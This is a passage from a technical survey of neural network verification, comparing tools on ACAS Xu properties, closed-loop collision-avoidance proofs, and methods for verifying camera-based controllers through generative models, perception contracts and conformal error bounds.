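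The tent function F(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5) shows how much faster the attack can be than random sampling. If only outputs from 0.999999 to 1 are unsafe, a million random samples may well miss every input that leads there. The unsafe outputs are the high ones, so the attack climbs instead of descending. Climbing from any start strictly between 0 and 1 leads towards the peak at 0.5. If the attack halves its step each time it overshoots, it gets close enough to the peak to find an unsafe output after a few dozen runs of the network.

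The attack can fail when the network's output has several peaks. Suppose only one peak is high enough to be unsafe, and its slopes cover a ten-thousandth of the input range. An attack that starts anywhere else climbs the wrong peak and stops there. The probability that ten thousand random starts all miss the right slopes is 37%. If the slopes covered a thousandth of the range, it would be less than one in ten thousand. Plain sampling has to hit the unsafe set itself, whereas an attack only has to start in the area from which the climb leads there. That area is usually much larger than the unsafe set, but neither size is known beforehand. A failed search therefore does not prove that the network is safe, and a complete verifier must still check it.

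On ACAS Xu, a quick search usually finds a counterexample if one exists. ReluVal found 31 of the 39 violations of property 2 in less than 0.2 seconds each. Its search missed the counterexample on N(5,3), so that network took it almost four hours. In the 2025 results, SobolBox found 43 of the 47 violations. It does little except search, spreading samples evenly over the input set and then improving the best ones with a standard optimiser. Its 118 answers that a property holds are not proofs, because it gives that answer when it has found no counterexample and estimates that one is unlikely. NNV, which also begins with a fixed number of simulations, reported 39 violations.

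Whether to search for counterexamples first depends on the mix of safe and unsafe tasks. The search can't find anything on a safe task, and three quarters of the ACAS Xu tasks are safe. MathWorks's settings for running alpha-beta-CROWN on ACAS Xu allow 10,000 restarts of the attack but apparently schedule it after a first round of bounds. This order makes sense because bounds alone settle many of the tasks within a second or two.

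RPM therefore has no speed advantage on violated properties over tools that search for violations first, at least on the two networks where anyone has measured it. RPM is more thorough within a region, because a linear program finds any violation there, however thin the unsafe part, while samples and attacks may miss it. But RPM's search is unguided, so in the worst case it reaches the unsafe region last and takes as long as it would for a proof.

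Even in that worst case, RPM can be faster than ReluVal. N(5,3) has 125,749 regions in the input set of property 2. At 30 milliseconds per region, RPM would list them all, and find the violation along the way, in about an hour on one core of the old laptop. ReluVal took more than three times as long on eight processors. One could also run an attack first and, if it fails, start RPM in the region where the attack came closest to a violation.

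### The fastest method for each task

The times above belong to three different tasks, and each has its own fastest method.

The fastest way to find one violation is to search for a counterexample by sampling or gradients, with a complete verifier for the cases the search misses. ReluVal's 0.03 seconds is typical of an easy case. RPM's 0.01 seconds is the shortest time reported in these comparisons, but it was measured on two networks that probably violate the property over a large part of the input set. For the hard cases, nnenum, alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT are the safest choices because they found all 47 violations in 2025.

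Over-approximation with splitting is the fastest way to prove that no violation exists, and nnenum has the shortest times on the dozen tasks compared above. PyRAT also completed all 139 proofs within the limit. Exact enumeration is now rarely competitive for these proofs. It did well on N(3,3) and N(4,2) in 2020 because the bounds available then were too loose for those networks, but the 2025 tools proved the property on both in less than two minutes.

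When the goal is the full reachable set, bounds cannot replace any part of the computation. Among the programs with published times for this task on all 45 networks, the face lattice is the fastest. It computed every output set for property 1 in almost nine hours total, while NNV, which had five hours for each set, completed fewer than a third of them. On a single core, the face lattice was also twice as fast as RPM.

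nnenum may be faster than the face-lattice program. Bak and colleagues reported that nnenum's enumeration was about 150 times faster than NNV on a task with 338,600 regions, while the face-lattice program was about fifty times faster than NNV on tasks of similar size. These figures suggest that nnenum is about three times as fast as the face-lattice program, but the order is uncertain because the two teams used different computers and Yang and colleagues did not include nnenum in their comparison.

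The usefulness of computing the full output set depends on how often it will be used. For the 45 networks, computing the output sets took about 120 times as long as checking one property against them. For a single property, a verifier that gives only a verdict is the better choice. Computing the full set may save time overall when there are dozens of properties to check on the same inputs and some are hard. A step-by-step analysis of a control loop also needs a set, not just a verdict, to pass to the next time step. None of the 186 competition tasks requires such a set, so a tool's competition ranking is a poor guide to how fast it would compute one.

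## Do the ACAS Xu results show that the aircraft stay apart?

Proofs of the ten properties do not show that two aircraft stay apart, because each property concerns a single advisory. Whether the aircraft collide depends on a long sequence of advisories, one per second, and on how both aircraft move between advisories. A network could satisfy property 3 by advising a left turn when an intruder is straight ahead, and a second later the system could advise a right turn that cancels it. The system may also switch between several of the 45 networks during an encounter.

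Closed-loop studies check whether a near mid-air collision can occur, meaning that the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically. The aircraft carrying the avoidance system is called the ownship.

### Searching forward

*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) divides the state space into small boxes, or cells. For each cell, it uses ReluVal to find every advisory that the networks could give there. It then computes where the aircraft could be one second later under each advisory and marks every cell that overlaps the result as reachable. The search starts from the states that can occur before the system acts, and ends when a near-collision cell becomes reachable or the set of reachable cells stops changing. If the set stops changing without including a near-collision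 cell, it is invariant, so the proof holds for all time.

Some ACAS X systems were not public, so Julian and Kochenderfer built two open-source imitations and trained networks for them.

| | VerticalCAS | HorizontalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Advisories | climb or descend | turn left or right |
| Networks | 9 | 40 |
| Hidden neurons per network | 125 | 125 |
| Intruder | flies level | flies straight at 185 ft/s |
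| Cells | 653,600 | 74.1 million |
| ReluVal queries | 52.5 million | 14.8 billion |
| Processor time for the queries | 5.5 hours | 227 hours |

Julian and Kochenderfer proved both systems safe, but with very different margins. The VerticalCAS proof still holds if the pilot's acceleration is off by up to 5 feet per second squared. HorizontalCAS keeps the aircraft at least 1,046 feet apart if the ownship, flying at 200 feet per second, turns exactly as advised. With a slightly larger tolerance on the turn rates, a near collision became reachable. They then retrained the networks with a lower penalty for issuing alerts. The new networks alert more often, and the proof holds when turn rates are off by up to 0.2 degrees per second.

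A failed proof may be a false alarm, because the method treats any advisory possible somewhere in a cell as possible everywhere in it.

Some failures point to a real weakness. When Julian and Kochenderfer let the VerticalCAS pilot respond up to three seconds late, near collisions became reachable because the system kept reversing its advice. If the intruder is just above, the system advises a descent. A pilot still following an older advisory to climb may pass above the intruder, and the system then advises a climb. A rule against reversing more than once restored the proof. For HorizontalCAS, allowing position errors of up to 5% of the distance made the queries take about a hundred times longer. The proof also failed, because many cells allowed both a strong left and a strong right turn.

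*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) criticises an earlier ACAS Xu analysis for checking the aircraft only at separate instants. Julian and Kochenderfer also work in one-second steps, but for HorizontalCAS this makes no difference, because the two aircraft move at most 385 feet relative to each other in a second. If they are 1,046 feet apart at the start and end of a second, they cannot come closer than about 850 feet in between.

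Clavière and colleagues enclose all positions the aircraft can reach between sensor readings. They apply this method to the 45-network design. Both aircraft fly at the same altitude, the ownship at 700 feet per second and the intruder at 600. The intruder appears 8,000 feet away with a heading that points into the sensor's range, and the analysis covers the next 20 seconds. Read literally, the heading condition leaves out a slower intruder that the ownship overtakes. According to Bak and Tran, forward analyses of this system, including the one by Clavière and colleagues, had verified only specific scenarios with small sets of starting states.

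### Searching backward from a collision

Bak and Tran tried to cover all speeds and starting positions. They assumed that the intruder flies straight, both aircraft fly at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship follows each advisory exactly and immediately. These assumptions favour the avoidance system.

Positions, headings and speeds vary continuously, so the networks can receive infinitely many inputs. Bak and Tran make the number finite by rounding the state before it enters a network. Their coarsest grid has position squares 500 feet wide, heading steps of 1.5 degrees and speed ranges of 100 feet per second. All states in one grid cell give the network the same input, so a single run of the network gives the advisory for the whole cell. The method doesn't require analyzing the network's layers, so it works for a network of any size or type, provided it has few inputs.

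The search then goes backward:

1. Divide all near-collision states into cells, with the intruder placed at the origin and flying east. The coarsest grid has 4 position squares, 11 ownship speeds, 12 intruder speeds and 240 headings. There are also five possible last advisories and two vertical cases, in which the aircraft are either at the same altitude throughout or losing vertical separation second by second. This makes 1,267,200 starting cells.
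2. Take one cell and run the motion backward for one second under its last advisory. The turn rate is constant during that second, so the motion is linear in the positions and velocity components. The earlier states therefore form a polytope, which Bak and Tran compute exactly as a star set.
3. List the grid cells that this polytope touches and run the network on each. The choice of network depends on the advisory before, so try all five. Keep only the cells where the network gives the advisory assumed in step 2, because the ownship would not have made that turn from the others.
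4. If a kept cell lies entirely beyond the system's range of 60,760 feet, an encounter can start there and end in a near collision. Otherwise, return to step 2 with the kept states. If no cells are left, no encounter leads to the collision along this path.

If every path ends without reaching the edge of the range, the rounded system is safe. If a path reaches it, Bak and Tran replay the encounter using the original networks without rounding. If the aircraft miss each other in the replay, they refine the grid and search again.

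They prove that this process ends with either a safe rounded system or a real near collision of the original one. The proof relies mainly on the fact that each one-second step can be undone. If a small ball of starting states leads to a near collision through the same advisories, the final states also fill some volume, and a fine enough grid has a cell entirely inside it. Replaying any path from that cell gives a real near collision.

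### Four flights

On a server with 128 virtual processors, analysis with the coarsest grid usually found a near collision in less than a minute, and replays with the original networks confirmed the near collision. Bak and Tran list four flights second by second. The last column of the table shows how close the aircraft would have come if both had flown straight on, calculated from their starting positions and speeds.

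| Flight | Ownship (ft/s) | Intruder (ft/s) | Steps | Final distance (ft) | Closest distance without turns (ft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: turn comes too late | 140 | 1,113 | 59 | 309 | about 490 |
| B: turn into the intruder's path | 114 | 1,100 | 62 | 254 | about 4,300 |
| C: fast ownship | 964 | 1,198 | 76 | 499 | about 4,700 |
| D: slow intruder | 111 | 390 | 158 | 471 | about 75 |

In flight A, the system advises a turn at the first reading within its range, but the slow ownship still doesn't get out of the way. Bak and Tran suggest either extending the range, which would probably require retraining, or adding an advisory not to turn.

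In flight B, the intruder approaches from behind on the left. Without any turns, it would have crossed behind the ownship and passed well to the right. When the intruder is still 54,540 feet away, the system advises a weak right turn. It keeps advising right turns for almost a minute, until the ownship has turned nearly 90 degrees and is in the intruder's path.

The system also causes the near collision in flight C. Without turns, the aircraft would have passed each other after about 39 seconds, with 36 seconds left before they lost vertical separation. Instead, a long right turn keeps them close until they lose it. Ten of the 45 networks control the ownship one after another during this flight, so checking any one of them alone would not have revealed the problem.

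Flight C is weaker evidence than the others because Bak and Tran's list assigns the sixth set of networks to a time of 50 seconds, while the list given earlier assigns it to 40 seconds. Flight C switches networks according to their list, so if 40 is correct, they analysed a slightly different switching rule. The other three flights are unaffected because both aircraft stay at the same altitude, where only the five networks for a time of zero are used.

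Flight D has the most ordinary speeds, about 75 and 265 miles per hour. The aircraft start on a collision course, and the system advises a weak left turn for 86 seconds. The intruder is then almost directly behind the ownship, and its angle changes from −179.3 to 179.4 degrees. The true change is just over one degree, but the network's input jumps by almost 360. At that step the advisory changes to strong right, which turns the ownship back. Bak and Tran think the jump probably caused the near collision.

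Simulation results can hide the kind of harm seen in flights B and C, because the usual risk measure compares the total number of near collisions with and without the system. A system that prevents many near collisions but causes a few still scores well.

Random simulation also rarely finds such flights. Bak and Tran simulated batches of 1.5 million encounters under the same assumptions. A batch contained an average of 17 near collisions when both aircraft were at the same altitude and 0.07 when altitude changed. The same-altitude near collisions mostly involved a slow ownship, at 133 feet per second on average, and a fast intruder, at 998, although one sentence in the paper reverses the two. None had an ownship faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found a same-altitude case with one at 882.

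### What the backward search proved

Bak and Tran did obtain a proof for ownship speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, with any permitted intruder speed. They halved the grid's position and speed steps, which gave 3.7 million starting cells, and the computation took about 32 minutes. But 1,000 feet per second is about 680 miles per hour, faster than an airliner normally cruises, so the proof would cover few unmanned aircraft.

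The proof also applies only to the rounded system. An engineer could make it apply to an aircraft by building the rounding into the software. The system would then behave like a lookup table again, but would need to store only the networks. Bak and Tran expect this to reduce performance slightly.

Bak and Tran also check for near collisions only once a second. Two aircraft that meet head-on at a combined 2,200 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in less than half a second, so they could pass through it between checks. One remedy would be to start the search from a circle with a radius of 1,700 feet instead of 500, because the aircraft move at most 1,200 feet relative to each other in the half second before or after a check. Bak and Tran mention that the method can be extended to continuous time, but they did not extend it.

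For comparison with HorizontalCAS, they also fixed the speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second. The search then proved the rounded prototype safe in 61 seconds. Even if all 128 processors were busy throughout, that is about two processor-hours, compared with 227 for Julian and Kochenderfer. The faster proof is weaker in one respect, because it covers only rounded inputs, while Julian and Kochenderfer's covers every input the networks can receive.

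### Verse and nnenum

Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues returned to forward analysis in *Assured Collision Avoidance for Learned Controllers*. At each one-second step, nnenum finds which advisories the network can give for the current set of states. Verse, a Python library for analysing several moving vehicles, then computes where each advisory could take the aircraft.

The ACAS Xu tests covered two encounters, each with the ownship starting anywhere on a line 2,000 feet long. In the first, the ownship flies at 148 feet per second and the intruder at 579. None of the computed sets of positions touched the intruder's path over 96 seconds, so the encounter was judged safe. In the second, the ownship flies at 690 feet per second and the intruder at 1,147, and about half of the sets crossed the intruder's path. This does not prove that a collision can happen, because the aircraft may cross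 the same point at different times.

The positive result also falls short of a full proof. Verse gives only a probabilistic guarantee, because it learns from simulations how quickly neighbouring trajectories move apart. Puthumanaillam and colleagues give no running times.

### The vertical benchmark in ARCH-COMP

The yearly ARCH-COMP comparison of closed-loop tools includes VCAS, a benchmark based on VerticalCAS. In Sasaki and colleagues' 2026 definition, nine networks, each with 100 hidden neurons, issue the advisories. The intruder starts 129 to 133 feet below the ownship, which is descending towards it at one of four speeds. The property requires the aircraft to be more than 100 feet apart vertically at each of the next ten one-second steps.

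The property should hold for every acceleration the pilot may choose, but the three tools that attempted the benchmark always used either the middle permitted acceleration or the worst one, which brings the ownship closest to the intruder.

| Descent speed (ft/s) | Pilot's acceleration | Result | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | middle | proved | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
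| 22.5 | middle | proved | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.001 |
| 25.5 | middle | violated | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.0003 |
| 28.5 | middle | violated | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.0003 |
| 19.5 | worst | proved | 0.12 | 0.27 | – |
| 22.5 | worst | violated | 0.06 | 0.20 | – |
| 25.5 | worst | violated | 0.04 | 0.03 | – |
| 28.5 | worst | violated | 0.03 | 0.04 | – |

These times are short because the task is small. Each network has three inputs, the starting set varies only in altitude, and the task runs for ten steps. CORA and JuliaReach needed custom programs for the benchmark, since neither supports switching between networks in discrete time.

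No advisory could have prevented the violations at 25.5 and 28.5 feet per second. An ownship that starts 129 feet above the intruder and descends at 25.5 feet per second is only 99.5 feet above it after two seconds, even if it immediately pulls up with the strongest acceleration in the benchmark, a third of gravity.

The violations also do not mean that the aircraft nearly collide. The encounter starts 25 seconds before horizontal separation is lost, and the property covers only the first ten seconds, so neither the violations nor the proofs cover the last 15. VCAS is useful for comparing tools, but it does not show whether VerticalCAS prevents collisions.

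### What this means for aircraft in service

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites performance standards for ACAS Xu issued by RTCA, a US aviation standards body. The 45 networks imitate an early prototype, so neither the near collisions that Bak and Tran found nor their proofs carry over to the standardised system.

The analysis of the prototype assumes that the intruder flies straight and the ownship responds instantly. This is the easy case, so a near collision under these assumptions is a serious finding, but a proof of separation may not apply once the intruder turns or the pilot reacts late. Some delay is likely because ACAS Xu sends its advisories to a remote pilot. No controller can guarantee separation from every intruder, because a faster aircraft that chases the ownship can eventually catch it.

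The risk from the near collisions depends on how often such encounters occur. The intruders in flights A, B and C fly at 750 miles per hour or more, roughly the speed of sound, which is rare in ordinary traffic. Aviation requirements are often stated as probabilities, and Clavière and colleagues quote a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Bak and Tran drew their random encounters evenly from all permitted speeds and angles, so their collision rate can't be compared with that limit. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) gives probabilistic guarantees for networks based on VerticalCAS, but these depend on the paper's random model of how the aircraft move.

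Recent closed-loop results are hard to find for the 45 networks and for ACAS sXu, the version for small drones. The 2026 VCAS times are for a different, vertical system. For small drones, the survey *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) cites a 2020 conference paper by Julian, Wu and others which, judging by its title, is only a step "towards verification" of the networks.

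## Can a loop that runs through a camera be verified?

An ACAS Xu network takes five numbers as input, and an engineer can write down a range for each. Describing the possible inputs this way is much harder for a network that steers by camera, because its input is an image.

A loop that runs through a camera is hard to verify partly because images have so many pixels. In the runway taxiing system described below, software shrinks each camera image from 200 by 360 colour pixels to 8 by 16 grey ones, but that still leaves 128 inputs. If a verifier halves the range of each input once, it has about 3 × 10^38 boxes to check.

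The other difficulty is that a proof has to cover every image the camera could record in a given state, and nobody has a formula for that set. No computer, however fast, would remove this difficulty. When the camera is two metres left of the centreline, for example, the image also depends on the light, the skid marks and the position of the painted dashes. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, write that no established method models the range of possible real-world images mathematically. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, give the example of a network that must recognise every image of a car five metres ahead. Such images vary with the car, the weather and whatever else is on the road.

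Many verifiers of image networks check the set of images produced by slightly varying every pixel of one recorded image. In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) object that such sets miss the structure of many real changes in a view. For example, a shadow across a runway changes some pixels too much to be included in the set. Most of the noise that the set does include would never come from a camera.

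### A network that draws the images

The main approach so far is to replace the camera with a second neural network. Sydney Katz (not the Guy Katz of the Reluplex paper), Corso and colleagues introduced it for the taxiing aircraft in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021). They trained a conditional generative adversarial network, or cGAN, which consists of two networks. The generator receives a state and a few random numbers, known as latent variables, and produces an image. The discriminator receives an image with its state and estimates the probability that the image is real. The discriminator is trained to distinguish real images from generated ones, while the generator is trained to produce images that the discriminator rates as real.

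The latent variables stand for everything about the view that the state leaves open. With the state fixed, different latent values give different images.

After training, Katz and colleagues discarded the discriminator and joined the generator to the controller. In the combined network, the image is a hidden layer, and the inputs are the state and the latent variables. For the taxiing aircraft, the combined network has four inputs instead of 128, and a verifier for state-based controllers can handle them.

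### The taxiing aircraft

The aircraft is a Cessna 208B with a camera on its right wing, taxiing at 5 metres per second. Its state consists of the distance p from the centreline and the heading error θ. One turn of the loop goes as follows:

1. The generator turns p, θ and two latent variables into an image of 128 pixels.
2. The control network estimates the state from the image. Call the estimates p̂ and θ̂.
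3. A fixed rule sets the steering angle, φ = −0.74p̂ − 0.44θ̂.
4. The aircraft moves. Its new distance is p + vΔt·sin θ and its new heading error is θ + (v/L)Δt·tan φ, where v is the speed, Δt the time step and L the 5 metres between the front and back wheels.

Katz and colleagues took the training images from the flight simulator X-Plane 11. They sampled 10,000 states along a 200-metre stretch of one runway, up to 11 metres from the centreline and up to 30 degrees off course. Their first generator used convolutional layers, which most verifiers of the time could not handle, so they trained a plain ReLU network with four hidden layers of 256 neurons to copy its images.

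The verification divided the state space into 16,384 cells (128 × 128). For each cell, a zonotope method with branch and bound found the smallest and largest steering angles that any state in the cell and any permitted latent values could produce. These limits determined which cells the aircraft could reach next, an approach Julian and Kochenderfer had already used for collision avoidance.

This proved that the aircraft stays on the runway, which extends 10 metres to each side of the centreline, from any starting position with a reasonably small heading error. In the undecided states, the aircraft is near an edge and pointing outwards, so it probably has no room to turn back. Katz and colleagues also computed which states the aircraft could reach from every position on the runway with a heading error of up to 10 degrees. After 16 seconds, the set of possible states had shrunk to a small invariant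 region near the centreline.

They report no computing time. The best available figure comes from Cai and colleagues, whose more precise version of the analysis took 51 machine-hours for the same number of cells, or about 11 seconds per cell.

### Listing every region of the loop

Vincent and Schwager adapted the same networks for RPM. They replaced the equations of motion with a trained ReLU network, which makes the whole loop piecewise affine. They also used a generator that takes only the state as input, without latent variables. Each state then has exactly one image and one successor, which makes it possible to look for fixed points.

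For positions within 5 metres of the centreline and headings within 15 degrees, RPM found 93,298 linear regions in 44 hours on a desktop with two Xeon processors. Earlier methods for finding regions of attraction had handled piecewise-affine systems with about a thousand regions.

The list of regions showed three fixed points, two stable and one unstable. A controller meant to follow the centreline should have only one stable point, but this aircraft settles at one of two, depending on where it starts. Katz and colleagues' result could not show this, because a set "near the centre" can contain any number of fixed points. The extra stable point may come from a fault in the controller or from the learned models of the camera or the motion.

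Vincent and Schwager then computed a region of attraction for each stable point by going back 51 steps, or about ten seconds, using the one-step list of regions instead of an unrolled network. The unrolled network would have 51 times as many neurons and at least as many regions. If the time per region grew in proportion to the number of neurons, listing them all would take at least 2,244 hours, or three months. RPM's shortcut for connected preimages could have skipped some of those regions, but each remaining one would still have taken a long time to process.

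Each backward step can split the current set into more pieces, because one polyhedron may overlap the images of several regions. Vincent and Schwager limited this growth by merging pieces after each step. Merging loses nothing here because a region of attraction describes only which states converge, not the paths they take. The final set has 13,805 polyhedra, far fewer than the number of regions in a single step.

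Cai and colleagues took 51 machine-hours to analyze a network exactly over four inputs instead of two, and over a state space more than four times as large. They ran the layer-by-layer tool nnenum on several different machines, so the comparison with RPM is rough, but it is consistent with the finding on ACAS Xu that RPM takes longer on each region.

### Composition and unrolling

Katz and colleagues' method loses precision in two places. It keeps only the range of steering angles for each cell, not how the angle depends on the state. It then rounds the result outwards to whole cells before the next step.

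Cai and colleagues reduced the first error by composition, analysing the generator, the controller and the motion together. They first added the equations of motion to the network as an extra layer and ran alpha-beta-CROWN. This failed because the equations use the tangent of the steering angle, which goes to infinity at 90 degrees, and the tool's initial rough bounds on the angle extended past 90 degrees. They then used nnenum to compute exact star sets for the network, and a linear approximation with a bounded error for the motion.

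To reduce the rounding error, they unrolled two steps and rounded only after the second. They also had to compute the first step separately so that the analysis did not skip the states in between. The table compares the three methods on the taxiing aircraft. The second column gives results for an analysis that starts from a single cell, and the third gives the number of cells in the final, unchanging set.

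| Method | Cells reachable after two steps | Cells in the final set | Machine time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues' method | 55 | 661 | not reported |
| Composition, one step | 40 | 383 | 51 hours |
| Composition, two steps unrolled | 25 | 240 | 3,955 hours |

Unrolling the second step made the final set about a third smaller but took 77 times as long. It took longer partly because each step has its own latent variables, so the two-step network has six inputs instead of four.

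All three methods show that the aircraft converges towards the centreline, so the extra precision changes only the size of the final set. Precision matters more when there is less margin. When Cai and colleagues doubled the height and width of the cells, only the two-step method could prove that the aircraft stays on the runway. With a less trained controller, both of their methods succeeded and the original one failed.

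### An emergency brake

Cai and colleagues also verified a car that brakes for a stationary vehicle. The state consists of the car's speed and its distance to the vehicle, and the state space is divided into 100 × 100 cells. The larger version of the system uses transformer layers and images with 3,072 values, 24 times as many as in the taxiing aircraft's images. Exact enumeration was infeasible for these networks, but the car's motion is linear, so alpha-beta-CROWN could bound the whole loop.

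With a reading every 0.05 seconds, the one-step method could not prove any cell safe, even for a car almost 60 metres away and nearly at rest, because it rounds reachable positions out to whole cells. Each cell is 0.6 metres long, and the slowest cars move at most 0.015 metres per step. But a car that starts at the edge closest to the obstacle crosses into the next cell, and the method then treats that whole cell as reachable. After 99 steps, or about five seconds, the computed set reaches the obstacle, while a real car at that speed would need more than three minutes.

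Longer steps reduce the problem, whether they come from unrolling or from a controller that acts less often:

| Controller | Unsafe in simulation | Proved safe, 1 step | Proved safe, 2 steps | Proved safe, 3 steps | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 20 readings per second | 3,463 | 0 | 384 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
| Convolutional, 10 per second | 3,521 | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 | 740 |
| Convolutional, 5 per second | 3,617 | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 | 348 |
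| Transformer, 10 per second | 3,517 | 390 | 2,890 | 5,707 | 776 |

(An appendix to the paper swaps the labels for 5 and 20 readings per second. The table follows the main text.)

The slower controllers brake slightly worse but are much easier to verify, so an engineer who chose by the number of cells proved safe would pick the one that reacts least often.

The three-step analysis took 374 machine-hours for the convolutional network and 3,609 for the transformer. Both systems have only two state variables, and Cai and colleagues warn that the time could grow exponentially with the number of variables.

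### Two competition benchmarks

VNN-COMP includes two benchmarks built from these systems. Both check open-loop properties.

The cGAN benchmark joins the braking car's image generator to a discriminator that also estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead. The combined network's inputs are the requested distance and four latent variables. A property holds if the estimated distance stays close to the requested one. In the 2025 results published by Kaulen and colleagues, alpha-beta-CROWN, NeuralSAT and PyRAT solved all 21 tasks, proving nine properties and finding counterexamples to the other twelve. SobolBox solved 19 tasks, nnenum 17 and NNV 16.

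Those twelve counterexamples matter when a generator replaces the camera. In each, the error exceeded the benchmark's tolerance, either because the generator drew the vehicle at the wrong distance or because the discriminator misjudged the distance in a correct image.

LinearizeNN uses the taxiing aircraft's joined network. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues had replaced this network with a set of simple linear formulas, one for each part of the input space, plus a margin for error. Each task checks that the network's true output stays within the margin:

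Ax + b + lower margin ≤ network output ≤ Ax + b + upper margin.

If the check succeeds everywhere, a verifier can analyse the loop with the formulas instead of the network. Six of the seven tools answered all 60 tasks, reporting that 59 properties hold and one is violated. The seventh, NNV, solved 41. SobolBox, one of the six, does not prove the properties it reports as holding.

Current tools can verify one pass through a small generative model of a camera within a competition's time limit. A closed-loop analysis repeats this check for thousands of cells, so it takes days or months of machine time.

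### Which images the proof covers

All of these proofs apply only to images the generator can produce. Cai and colleagues state that safety with the cGAN does not guarantee safety in the real world.

The generator can produce only a tiny fraction of the images a camera might record. It has four inputs, so its images form a surface of at most four dimensions in a 128-dimensional space. Almost any real image lies off that surface, if only because of sensor noise. Katz and colleagues therefore measure how far real images are from the surface. For each training image, they use a verifier to find the closest image the generator can produce. A distance of 1 corresponds to changing one pixel from white to black. Their recall metric is the share of training images that lie within a chosen distance of the closest generated image.

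Recall is useful for comparing generators. It revealed that one of Katz and colleagues' generators drew only the views between the painted dashes, a common failure known as mode collapse. Without such a check, mode collapse could go unnoticed, because the proof is easier when the controller has fewer images to handle.

Even with high recall, the proof doesn't extend to the training images, because a controller may react differently to an image that is only close to a generated one. Katz and colleagues suggest adding pixel noise to the generated images in future work. That would cover a neighbourhood of the surface but also bring back the 128 pixel inputs. Their metric uses simulated images of one stretch of runway, so it doesn't cover rain, dusk or another airport.

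The proofs don't even cover every image the generators can draw. Katz and colleagues trained their generator with latent values between −1 and 1, but verified only values between −0.8 and 0.8 because they found flawed images near the ends of the range. This leaves out 36% of the latent square. The braking system's analysis is far more restricted, covering only latent values within 0.01 of zero, although its generator is designed for four values drawn from a standard normal distribution. A random draw has about a four in a billion chance of having all four values in that range, so the proofs cover almost none of the possible changes in the scene.

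The analysis is too cautious in letting the latent variables take any permitted values at every step. The painted dashes can therefore jump around from one image to the next, whereas a real aircraft passes them in order.

### Bounding the error instead of the image

Geometry can replace the trained generator when the scene is simple enough. Estornell and colleagues use geometric transformations to map states to images, in a form whose output a verifier can bound. They prove that the resulting reachable sets contain every state the modelled system can reach. Whether this holds for the real system depends on how well the geometry describes the scene, and Cai and colleagues consider geometric camera models unsuitable for complex scenes.

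Another approach describes the perception network with a perception contract, which gives, for each state, a set that should contain the network's estimate. This avoids having to describe images. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) defines the contract as an over-approximation of the real perception module over at least part of the possible environments. The contract must also be tight enough to prove that the whole loop is safe.

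For example, suppose a robot on a line estimates its position x by camera, with an error e, and moves halfway from its estimated position towards 0. Its next position is

x − 0.5(x + e) = 0.5x − 0.5e.

If the contract limits the error to 0.2, then |x| is at most half its previous value, plus 0.1. This bound is enough to prove, without using any images, that a robot that starts between −1 and 1 never leaves that interval and that its distance from 0 eventually falls to about 0.2 or less.

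Showing that the contract is true requires dealing with the images again. According to *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, earlier work built contracts from data for lane keeping and automated landing and used them to prove safety. But the real perception system is too complicated for anyone to prove that it meets its contract, so researchers check this on recorded data. The paper's own method uses contracts while the robot is running to infer the set of states that fit the current observation, then chooses an action for the riskiest of them.

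### Bounds that hold with a chosen probability

Conformal prediction gives the probability that an error bound will hold, without assuming anything about how the perception network works. An engineer could collect 99 new images with known states, measure the error on each, and take the 95th smallest error as the bound. If the next image comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100 errors, so it has at least a 95% chance of staying within the bound.

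The control part of the argument is still an ordinary proof that the robot is safe if the error stays within the bound. But that condition now holds only with some probability, so the conclusion that the robot is safe is also probabilistic.

That probability is harder to obtain for a loop because a loop uses many images. Over 50 steps, risks of 5% per step add up to more than 100%, so they guarantee nothing together. To keep the total at 5%, each step's risk can be only 0.1%, which requires at least 999 calibration images. The engineer can instead record whole runs and rank them by their largest error, so that one bound covers a complete run. In both cases the calibration data must resemble what the robot will meet, and the states it visits depend on its controller.

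One bound for all states can also be far too loose. Suppose the camera on the line robot is accurate near 0 and worse further away, with an error of at most 0.02 + 0.2|x|. The largest error between −1 and 1 is 0.22, and using this figure everywhere proves only that the robot settles within 0.22 of the target. With the state-dependent bound, the robot's distance from the target after the next step is at most 0.6|x| + 0.01, so it settles within 0.025.

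Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) use conformal bounds of this kind in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*. They let the bound vary with the state, whereas earlier methods let it vary with time, and they use an optimiser to choose a bound that suits the control proof. On mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, they obtained tighter safety guarantees than the best previous method.

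*VISION-SLS* (2026) also learns an error bound that depends on the state, and plans with it. In a test world with light and dark areas, the planned route passes through the area where perception is most accurate, which reduces uncertainty about the final position. On a model racing car, the method kept 100% of runs safe, compared with 93% reported for an earlier method. This is one of the few direct comparisons between such methods, but the car used 64 lidar readings instead of a camera. The safety guarantee is deterministic, but it holds only if the learned error bound is valid.

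*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) models the loop as an interval Markov chain, in which the probability of moving from one state to another is known only to lie within a range. A verifier then computes the worst-case risk. For instance, if the chance of entering an unsafe state is between 0 and 0.1% at each of 50 steps, the total risk is at most about 4.9%.

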